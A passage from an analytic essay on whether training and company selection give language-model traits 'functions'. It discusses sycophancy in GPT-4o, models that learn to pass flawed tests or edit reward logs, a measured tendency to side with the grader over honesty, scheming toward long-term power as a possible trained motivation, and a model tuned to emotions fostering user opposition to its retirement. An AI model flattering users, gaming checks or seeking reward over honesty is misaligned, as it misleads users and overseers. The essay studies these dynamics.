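The parties' harsher style is a clearer example of a function that the platform did not intend, but the parties did intend it, since they attacked their opponents to reach more people. To have a function that nobody intended, a style would have to spread because it held attention, among people who copied it without knowing why it worked. That probably happens often on a site where millions of people imitate whatever is popular, but none of these studies documents a case.

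## Whether training gives a model's parts and traits selected functions

Engineers at a social media company who keep a ranking rule have usually seen it beat another rule in a test. Nobody makes such a comparison for most of a language model's parts and traits. A training algorithm adjusts billions of connections, and these adjustments produce the model's traits. Some philosophers think this process is similar enough to natural selection to give the connections and traits functions of their own.

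### Training as a kind of selection

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue most directly that training gives parts of a model selected functions. They ask whether models have internal states that represent the world, which one family of theories says only states with functions can do. Pretraining adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called its weights, to reduce the "loss", a measure of how badly the network predicts text. Arrangements of weights that reduce the loss tend to stay, much as inherited traits that help animals survive do. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that an arrangement's function depends on its role in reducing the loss.

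One example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A second, smaller program could then predict from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Training presumably produced this record of the board because information about where the pieces are makes the next legal move easier to predict. If so, the record is for predicting moves, as a fan's steep blades are for cooling. If the network never used the record to predict moves, the record would not have that function.

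Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They think AI models undergo selection at least as much as other artifacts do, because developers make so many design choices, but add that a history of learning may confer functions even without selection. They also distinguish a model's "proximate" function, which is to predict the next token, from "ultimate" functions that it performs by predicting tokens. When developers fine-tune a model on people's rankings of its answers, and the rankings depend partly on truthfulness, the model acquires the ultimate function of producing true statements, so a false answer is a failure even if it is a likely sequence of words.

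But people can only reward answers they believe to be true. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of medical answers, pick the accurate one in 90, and choose whichever sounds more confident in the other 10. Accuracy then explains most of the reinforcement, and confidence explains the rest. On a selection theory, sounding confident therefore has a function too, although the raters were told to judge only truth.

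Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks it would be odd if fine-tuning made the difference to whether a model's outputs are meaningful, because it is a relatively marginal procedure and pretraining accounts for most of what impresses people about these models. Grindrod reports that Patrick Butlin doubted in 2021 that the outputs could be meaningful, because predicting missing words concerns only relations between words. Butlin has since changed his position, but Grindrod still finds the doubt persuasive for pretraining. The worry about fine-tuning is reasonable when applied to meaning, but it has less force against functions, because brief selection can change what a feature is for without making the product much more impressive.

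### One network and no offspring

Natural selection works on populations, whereas pretraining usually changes a single network. For example, if the training algorithm calculates that the loss would fall if a connection with a strength of 0.30 were slightly stronger, it raises the strength to 0.31. The network doesn't compete with others that have different connection strengths, and no network reproduces. The developers end with the network they started with, altered many thousands of times.

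Goldstein and Levinstein think the main difference between natural selection and training is that mutations are random, while training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. They argue that this does not matter, because both processes give a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They are probably right about randomness, since manufacturers also introduce changes on purpose and Eaton still counts their choices as selection. But their argument does not identify any rivals for training to select among.

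Under Millikan's definition, a direct function requires both copying and rivals that could have been copied instead. A network's weights meet the copying requirement as easily as the Earth's orbit does, because their current values would have been different if their earlier values had been. But in pretraining, the only candidates for rivals are earlier states of the same network. Othello-GPT presumably predicted moves less well before it had a record of the board, but treating its earlier state as a rival that training could have copied instead stretches the definition.

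Derived functions fit pretraining better. Conley and Roloff used them to explain how an octopus learns to avoid crabs, and the same explanation works for pretraining. Researchers keep using today's training algorithms because earlier runs produced networks with low error, so producing such networks is a direct function of the algorithms. Whatever an algorithm builds into a network as its normal way of lowering error therefore has the derived function of lowering error, even if nothing copies the network's weights.

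Whether training gives a particular trait a selected function depends on how we describe the function of the process that produced it. If a reinforcement learning algorithm's function is to raise whatever score developers supply, a habit of flattery that raises the score has the derived function of raising it. If the training run's function is to make an honest assistant, the same habit is a defect in the product. Millikan can accept both descriptions, just as she can accept that a jug's spout fulfills its function of pouring but not its function of looking elegant.

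Reinforcement learning also offers a better candidate for a direct function. In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Suppose three of eight answers open by praising the user's question, and they score higher than the other five partly because of the praise. Later answers open with praise because those three did, and would have opened differently if the other five had scored higher. The three answers are the ancestors, and the other five are the rivals. The network copies the praise, as a potter copies jugs, and the praise has the direct function of raising the score.

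Garson's theory might suit a neural network better because it does not require copying. But his 2024 definition does require individuals of the same type that help or hinder one another's use of a common resource. Answers to a prompt compete for probability, which must add up to 1, so one style can gain only if others lose. Patterns inside a network may also compete. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. It first memorised the examples it saw, then switched to a general method that places the numbers on a circle. If both solutions were present for a time, each left the other less error to reduce, and the memorised solution lost.

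Many training setups also weaken every connection slightly at each step, so a connection stays strong only if it keeps lowering the loss. This is close to Garson's idea of something that lasts because of what it does.

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about learning in brains. In *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012) quote Francis Crick's remark that a theory of selection among synapses, the junctions between brain cells, "would describe almost all theories of neural nets." Adams proposed that a synapse replicates when it grows stronger. Fernando and colleagues reply that in evolution the two copies normally separate. They prefer John Maynard Smith's definition of a unit of evolution as something that multiplies, passes on its traits and varies. By that standard, they consider most learning in the brain "selectionist"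 but not truly Darwinian. The same description fits the weights of a language model. This kind of selection may be enough for Garson, but it doesn't meet Millikan's requirements for a direct function.

### Reinforcement and the replicator rule

The likeness between reinforcement and selection is partly mathematical. Evolutionary theorists use the replicator rule to describe how the share of each type in a population changes from one generation to the next. With reward in place of biological fitness, it is:

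*new share* = *old share* × *reward* ÷ *average reward*

Suppose a model answers in two styles, each half the time, and the styles receive average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. The overall average is 0.55, so after one round the first style's share is 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.55. Each round multiplies the ratio between the styles by 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2. After ten rounds the ratio is about 6.2 to 1, and the first style's share is 0.86.

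One way to follow this rule exactly is to generate 1,000 answers, keep each with a probability equal to its reward, and train the model to reproduce the mixture that remains. On average this keeps 300 answers in the first style and 250 in the second, and 300 ÷ 550 is again about 0.55. Other learning rules adjust the shares in small steps, for which the replicator rule has a second form:

*change in share* ∝ *share* × (*reward* − *average reward*)

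Some of these rules match it exactly and others only resemble it.

| Learning rule | Relation to the replicator rule |
|---|---|
| Keep answers in proportion to their reward and retrain on them | Exact, if the sample is very large and the model reproduces the mixture perfectly |
| Bayesian updating, with a hypothesis's probability as its share and its likelihood as its reward | Exact |
| Multiply each share by *e*<sup>reward</sup>, then rescale so that the shares add up to 1 | Exact if *e*<sup>reward</sup> counts as the fitness; the first style reaches only 0.73 after ten rounds |
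| After each answer, shift probability towards its style in proportion to its reward | Matches the small-step form on average, though single runs wander |
| Basic policy gradient, which adjusts a separate score for each style to raise the average reward | Resembles the small-step form; with two styles, shares change at half the speed when they are equal, and at about a fiftieth when one style has 1% |
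| Reinforcement learning in a large language model | Resembles it; answers share connections, so reinforcing one also changes others |

Even where the match is good, it usually holds only on average. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi note that researchers who apply replicator dynamics to groups of learning agents often average out the randomness of exploration and training to see the overall trend.

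Starting shares can matter as much as rewards. If the better style starts at 1% instead of 50%, the exact rule brings it to only about 6% after ten rounds, and it does not overtake the other style until the 26th. A basic policy gradient slows the growth of rare styles much further. The research group Geodesic explores such effects, including one it calls "rich-get-richer", in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*. A habit that a model already has after pretraining therefore has an advantage over a better-rewarded habit that the model rarely tries.

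None of this proves that training confers functions, because the mathematics applies too widely. Fernando and colleagues discuss a more general formula by the geneticist George Price, which also allows for traits that change as they pass on. It describes any process in which changes in the amount of something correlate with one of its properties. Price told a friend that it applies equally to choosing radio stations by turning a dial and to biological evolution. Fernando and colleagues make a similar point about an equation for evolving molecules: "nothing replicates when one numerically solves the Eigen equation."

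Real copying can also produce different results from reward-driven learning. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task action in 80% of generations and the conduct action in the other 20%. Within a generation, the rewarded action is the same for every agent, and only agents that took it leave copies.

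Suppose an environment rewards the task 80% of the time and conduct the other 20%. A learner that maximised its average reward would always choose the task and succeed 80% of the time. A lineage whose copies all chose the task would die out the first time the environment rewarded conduct. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run splits its copies 80 to 20 between the task and conduct, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. This result depends on shared risk and all-or-nothing survival, which ordinary training lacks, so we can't assume that every result about evolving populations applies to training just because we call it "selection".

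### What the parts of an opaque network are for

The parts of a model might get functions from engineers' intentions as well as from selection. An engineer who puts a fan in a laptop intends it to cool the laptop, but nobody puts a particular circuit into a language model for a purpose. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts of opaque networks get no functions from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work.

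*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* answers this with a theory of "deployment functions", which has two steps:

- **System:** An AI system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
- **Component:** A part has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to the system's deployment function.

A part can have a function even if the engineers do not know about it. The paper's example is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea, and the plates help it do so. Forming plates is therefore the minerals' function. Similarly, if a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions and a circuit in it retrieves the names of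 capital cities, retrieving them is the circuit's function, even if pretraining rewarded only predicting text.

The theory applies the simplest intentionalism to the whole system and something like Cummins's analysis to its parts. This solves one of Cummins's problems, because people's purposes determine which of the system's many capacities to analyse. It is less clear that the theory explains malfunction. As stated, a part has a function only if it contributes something, so a fan with a seized bearing has no function to fail at, and neither does a circuit that has never retrieved the right capital. According to the paper, a part malfunctions when it does not make its "characteristic" contribution. If a circuit usually works, its performance on other prompts can show what is characteristic, but if it has never worked, we would need a history or a similar circuit in another model.

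Roman concrete also fits a selection theory. If builders kept using a recipe because earlier harbour walls had lasted, the minerals have the selected function of forming plates, even if the builders knew nothing about the plates. The theories would differ on the first wall, because its minerals could have a deployment function before they had any history of success.

A part that training kept for an effect nobody wants would also have a selected function but no deployment function. Suppose a circuit detects a user's opinion and pushes the answer towards it, and training strengthened the circuit because this raised the score. If people deploy and use the model only for accurate answers, the circuit has no deployment function, but on a selection theory its function is to raise the score.

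The paper counts independence from training history as an advantage, because researchers who study models' internals mostly want to explain performance on the tasks people now use them for. That seems right for a researcher trying to improve a model's performance, but an engineer who wants to know why an unwanted circuit reappears in every training run has to look at the training history.

### Patterns that cause their own selection

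Researchers who worry about the aims of future AI systems use the same reasoning to predict those aims. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts from the principle that a cognitive pattern in an AI tends to spread if it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. A cognitive pattern is any computation that influences what the AI does, such as one that makes a robot grab rubbish when it sees some. If grabbing rubbish earns reward, reinforcement learning gives that pattern more influence.

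One way to estimate how strongly training favours a pattern is to work out what actions the pattern would cause, then trace how far those actions lead to the pattern having influence once the AI is in use. For example, a coding agent's reward might depend on how many tests its code passes and on a score from another model. If one of ten tests is wrong, an agent that cares only about writing correct code passes nine, while an agent that cares about passing tests passes all ten. Training favours the second agent, even though the developers wanted the first.

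Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motivation that could earn the maximum:

- **Fitness-seeking:** The AI wants reward, or wants to be selected.
- **Scheming:** The AI wants something that being selected would help it get later, such as long-term power.
- **A kludge:** The AI has a patchwork of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the scoring model, that together earn full reward.

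All three can produce the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards. The motivations developers intend are usually not among the fittest, because rewards rarely match intentions perfectly.

The intended motivations may still survive training. Their model has a second component, "implicit priors", which covers everything other than fitness that makes a pattern more or less likely. Pretraining makes some patterns common from the start, and simple or fast patterns may be easier for training to find. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without cheating in ways that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. These models are like the pair of styles in which the better-rewarded one starts at 1%. Developers also test models and change the training if they dislike the results, which can favour the intended motivations, or other motivations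 that lead a model to pass the tests.

The order of events in training may matter too much for any such model to work well. An AI that loses reward early for a crude form of cheating may never try a subtler form that would succeed. Mallen and Shlegeris admit that their approach would not predict much if this kind of history mostly determines the outcome.

Their model also helps to distinguish a pattern's aim from its function. They imagine an AI that wants a high reward number in its log files. If it can raise that number only by passing more tests, its real reward also rises and training strengthens the pattern. If it can edit the logs directly, it can raise the number without raising its real reward, so training does not strengthen the pattern. The pattern may therefore aim at the logged number, but on a selection theory its function is to earn the reward that the training algorithm uses.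 A pattern can also have a function without aiming at anything, as a heart does. Opening a reply with praise may have the function of raising the score even if nothing in the AI represents a score.

### Evidence of reward-seeking

Researchers have recently tested whether training also produces models that do aim at the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking by how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader (the process that scores its outputs) will reward. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model acts like a model with its developers' goals whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

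Højmark and colleagues made two copies of the same model and trained them on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. They used documents rather than a prompt because the model might not believe a prompt, or might recognise it as a test.

They applied the method to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one coding test, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete the task.

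| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues also averaged results from 14 coding evaluations in which the documents described preferences about programming style, such as whether to use double quotes. The model's tendency to side with the grader against users or developers grew during the run, although the trend varied between evaluations. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, which makes it less likely that later versions simply responded more to documents of any kind. In a separate comparison using another model, gpt-oss-120b, a version trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's supposed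 preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning strengthens a habit of working out what the grader wants because this earns reward, but they do not establish it. The later o3 may have become better at working out what any situation calls for, with sensitivity to graders as a by-product. In that case, there would have been selection of that sensitivity but not selection for it. A stronger test would compare two training runs that were identical except that guessing the grader's wishes earned extra reward in only one.

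Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research helped to write, addresses the general question of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that change how common a trait is, and tests the framework on several training pipelines.

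A simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL* (2026) suggests that variety in training is one such pressure. In the mathematical model, enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at first. For example, an AI might train in 100 environments whose graders each reward something different. A habit of using double quotes might raise its score in one of them, while working out what the grader rewards could raise its score in all 100. With only one environment, training might reinforce either habit, and the developers could not tell from the score which one the AI had.

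## How companies and users choose between model versions

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an unusually well-documented example of how a company chooses which model version to release, because OpenAI published an explanation and employees described the decision to reporters.

### The April 2025 update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of the update, each with a slightly different recipe for improving the model's science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety and A/B tested them on some users. A version that staff called HH won. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

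HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought HH flattered users too much and was too eager to keep them talking. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, in which some expert testers felt the model was slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. In both accounts, the company released HH because it had done well with users. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the flattery could not lower HH's scores.

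OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and users soon complained about the model's absurd praise. One user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, and the model replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to curb the praise, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, known as GG.

OpenAI traced part of the problem to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a made-up example of how this could happen, the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal scores them 0.7 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 60% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.72. If its share falls to 40%, the flattering answer scores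 higher, 0.78 to 0.74, even though the main signal's scores haven't changed.

Users had shaped GPT-4o before this update too. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, by ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI trained the model on people's choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices were not much better at science or reasoning in OpenAI's tests.

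### What an A/B test can select

An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so a large enough difference in user behaviour between the groups probably comes from the versions themselves. A test with enough users can detect even a tiny difference. For example, if 50% of people return the next day to the current version and 50.5% return to a candidate, the gap could easily be due to chance with 1,000 users in each group. With 100,000 in each, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in only about one test in 40. A company can therefore choose a version for an effect that none of its staff would notice by talking to the model.

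But the test compares whole versions. HH combined the new feedback signal with changes to memory and fresher data, so OpenAI could not tell from its higher return rate which of these brought people back. The company had assessed the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It concluded that they may have caused the excess flattery only in combination.

A company sometimes chooses between model versions without being able to describe how they differ. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company released a version of GPT-4o in August 2024 that users tended to prefer in experiments, but it did not yet have a way to tell them exactly how the responses had changed. A violin maker can similarly copy the better of two instruments without knowing why it sounds better.

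HH won its test but then met with great hostility. One possible reason is that the people who complain in public are not typical users. Another is that users may enjoy praise in one answer but find it grating after 20, or after seeing strangers' screenshots of the same praise for worse ideas. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for relying too much on short-term feedback. It withdrew HH so quickly that we can't tell whether the higher return rate would have lasted.

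### The version that stayed

OpenAI told users that the restored version, GG, was more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG. OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because GG, which dated from late March, was better at maths, science and coding.

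On this account, OpenAI restored GG for its gains in maths and coding, not for its agreeableness. The agreeableness came back along with those gains, as the green colour came along with small size in Sober's toy. Neither account explains how GG beat its rivals in March, so agreeableness may have helped it then.

The public outcry led OpenAI to withdraw the most flattering version of GPT-4o, which left GG, the next most recent version, in place. GG was apparently the default for more than three months, although OpenAI's chief executive had called it too sycophantic. OpenAI's release notes list only one more change to GPT-4o before GPT-5 replaced it in August, a fix to the way it called its image generator, but OpenAI may have made changes that it did not list.

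### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested the loss of the agreeable model, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, replied, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying customers, and Altman said the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it.

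People who campaigned to save GPT-4o missed more than its flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. In a larger collection of about 57,000 posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that about 15% were mainly about experiences with the model and another 15% about how OpenAI had treated its users. People who post under a campaign's hashtag are not a random sample of users, so these figures describe only the campaign.

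In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT at OpenAI, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That same month, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec that discourages language likely to foster emotional reliance on the assistant.

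In December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he wanted to pause side projects for eight weeks. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that he also called for "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped to produce HH. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* reports that by February he was telling staff that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month. The public record does not show whether a change in the model's personality contributed to this growth.

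OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it was doing so because newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this was about 100,000 people.

Campaigners disputed the second reason. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a petition in which they argued that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5, that users had to change back by hand, and that free users could not choose GPT-4o at all. The objection is reasonable, because usage under a default mostly shows who cares enough to change it, unlike an A/B test, which gives each version to similar groups of people. Still, the low figure suggests that few paying customers felt strongly about GPT-4o.

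OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. Later that month about 30 people held a vigil outside its headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes, and by October 2026 the main petition had nearly 24,000 signatures. Some campaigners who had asked for the model's return now ask OpenAI to publish its weights, or at least not to delete them. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group requested the version from March 2025. If that version was GG, the coalition wanted to preserve one that Altman had found too sycophantic.

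Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI will shut down the remaining general-purpose versions there on 14 January 2027. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that fans of that newer model consider its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. Some users may simply dislike losing a familiar model, whatever its personality.

### What passes from one version to the next

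Millikan's direct functions require copying, and several things can carry a trait from one version of a model to the next.

Weights are the most obvious thing one model version can inherit from another. OpenAI says that each update to GPT-4o involved new post-training, which starts from a pretrained base model and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Two updates made this way are more like siblings than parent and child. Both inherit what the network learned in pretraining, but the second need not inherit the changes that post-training made to the first.

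Engineers also reuse the training process from earlier models, testing many small adjustments and combining the ones that work. A new model can descend from more than one line of earlier models. OpenAI describes GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as its first model to combine the training methods of its coding models with those of GPT-5.

A released model can also influence its successor through preference data. When a company trains the next model on people's ratings of the old model's answers, people can reward only the answers the old model gave. If it never contradicted anyone, the data would contain no approval of tactful disagreement.

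Old models can also supply the training examples. OpenAI says it fine-tunes models on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how a strange habit probably spread this way. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses after GPT-5.1 launched.

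Investigators found that the habit was concentrated in a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The investigators then compared answers to the same task with and without the creatures, and found that OpenAI had been rewarding the creatures without realising it. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for nerdy playfulness scored the answers with creatures higher.

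As the habit grew in the Nerdy personality during training, it grew by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality. OpenAI thinks that answers mentioning the creatures then entered the data for later fine-tuning, and it found many of them in the data for GPT-5.5. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 had without it. By Roloff's test, this looks like copying, since GPT-5.5 would probably have mentioned fewer goblins if earlier models had mentioned fewer. OpenAI has since removed the reward signal and filtered out training examples that mention the creatures. Flattery could spread the same way, and it would be harder to filter out because no short list of words identifies it.

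Developers can also copy a trait on purpose. OpenAI says feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If GPT-4o had been brusque, nobody would have asked for its warmth back, and the later models might have been less warm. Some users built their own substitutes for GPT-4o, which they trained using the original model.

Companies also reuse evaluation suites from one model version to the next. The suites don't transmit traits to the new model, but they can influence which candidate staff choose, much as a kennel club's breed standard influences which puppies breeders keep. A test for sycophancy, for example, can lead staff to reject a sycophantic candidate.

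Versions of a model therefore form a lineage, though it includes siblings, merged models and traits copied from other models. This is enough for a trait to have a direct function, because Millikan's definition concerns features and does not require a whole model to descend from another. By contrast, when OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in August 2025, it kept the model available for six more months, partly for its warmth, without copying anything. The warmth might have a function on that basis under Garson's theory, since models compete for a company's users and computing power, but under Millikan's it would not have one until it appeared in a successor.

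*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, such a model contributes to its own survival without aiming to survive.

### Opposing pressures

User approval is only one influence on which version a company keeps. Other influences act at different times, and some favour less agreeable versions.

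| Pressure | When it acts | Example | Effect on agreeable versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approval | During training and A/B tests | HH won its test | Favours them |
| Targets for use | When managers set priorities | The goal of 5% more daily users | Favours them if agreement brings people back |
| Tests before release | Before everyone gets the model | The sycophancy tests that OpenAI added after HH | Works against them |
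| Public reaction | Within days of a release | Complaints about HH, then protests over GPT-4o | Has worked both ways |
| Lawsuits and investigations | Months or years later | Suits by eight states in October 2026 | Works against them |

The HH episode changed the second half of this process more than the first. OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over personality and other behavioural problems, even when A/B tests look good. But it still collects users' ratings, and the October target gave managers a reason to care about them. In March 2026 the company updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which suggests that it sometimes removes habits that could prolong conversations.

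Legal pressure comes after a company has already chosen which model version to offer. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT about suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more suits followed in November, and ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that the plaintiffs consider GPT-4o's safeguards inadequate. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states sued in October, eight months after GPT-4o was removed from ChatGPT. A lawsuit cannot change the decision to offer a version that has since been retired, but the prospect of being sued may affect which version a company chooses next.

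Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The states also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and create dependency. No court had ruled on these accusations when the suits appeared, and in December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that the bereaved families were still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

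The investigations may also produce better evidence about selection. In June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reports that the subpoena demands records about sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged. If those records include test results for rejected model versions, they could show whether OpenAI repeatedly passed over less agreeable versions because fewer people came back to them.

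## Whether agreeableness and engagement-seeking are selected for

Agreeableness has a selected function only if companies reinforced or kept it because agreement itself won users' approval or brought them back. If users preferred certain versions for other reasons, and those versions merely happened to agree more, there was selection of agreement but not selection for it. Records of rejected model versions may never become public, but researchers have run their own tests of what users approve of and come back to.

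Suppose a company builds four versions of a model. They differ only in whether they use a warm tone and whether they agree with users' false claims. The company gives each version to a large random group of users and records how many return within a week. Here are two possible sets of results:

| Version | Return rate if warmth does the work | Return rate if agreement does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
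| Neither | 40% | 40% |
| Warm tone only | 46% | 41% |
| Agreement only | 40% | 45% |
| Both | 46% | 46% |

A company that compares only the first version with the last will see a rise from 40% to 46% in both cases and will release the last version. The company could remove the agreement without losing any users if warmth caused the rise, but it would lose five of the six points if agreement caused most of it. In that second case, bringing users back is a selected function of agreement in later versions that copy it. OpenAI's test of HH compared whole versions, so it could not distinguish these cases.

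### Traits that accompany success

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for an audience. For each product, election candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Another language model simulated 20 people with different personalities, who chose between the messages, and training reinforced the message most of them chose. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Misleading sales claims, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour became more common in nine of ten comparisons. El and Zou conclude that competing for an audience makes a model behave worse.

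The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% after the more elaborate training. The trained model beat the untrained one in 57.5% of contests, but the false posts can explain only a small part of this success. Even if every one of them had won, they would have supplied only about 2.4 of the 7.5 points by which the trained model exceeded an even split. The same training helped Llama win 52.4% of its contests, even though disinformation in its posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

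The audience was artificial, but real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. Although El and Zou did not measure flattery, their results are a reason not to assume that a trait helped a model succeed just because the trait and the success increased together.

### What people reward when they compare answers

A model can first be rewarded for agreeing when developers train it on people's choices between answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues analysed choices that Anthropic had collected to train its models to be helpful. They described each pair of answers by 23 features and estimated how much each feature influenced people's choices when the others were equal. People were somewhat more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, and also if it was truthful.

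This kind of analysis can adjust only for the features it lists. However, the 23 features predicted 71.3% of choices in new data, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters, so the list seems to omit little that a much larger model could detect.

Agreeing with a user who is right is good service, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took account of whether the user's claim was valid. They had a language model grade answers on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating their claim. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

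| User's claim | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors vote on answers from two models, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. People's overall preference for agreement is weak and often appears where the user was right. But Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with moral claims that the grader considered invalid, while Community Alignment's participants slightly disfavoured it. Whether preference data rewards inappropriate agreement therefore depends on whom a company asks and how. The Arena result is harder to interpret because the more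 agreeable model may also have written better answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when data is full of valid claims, people could reward agreement for a good reason and still teach a model to agree in general. The model would then agree with false claims too, even though people had rewarded only agreement with true ones.

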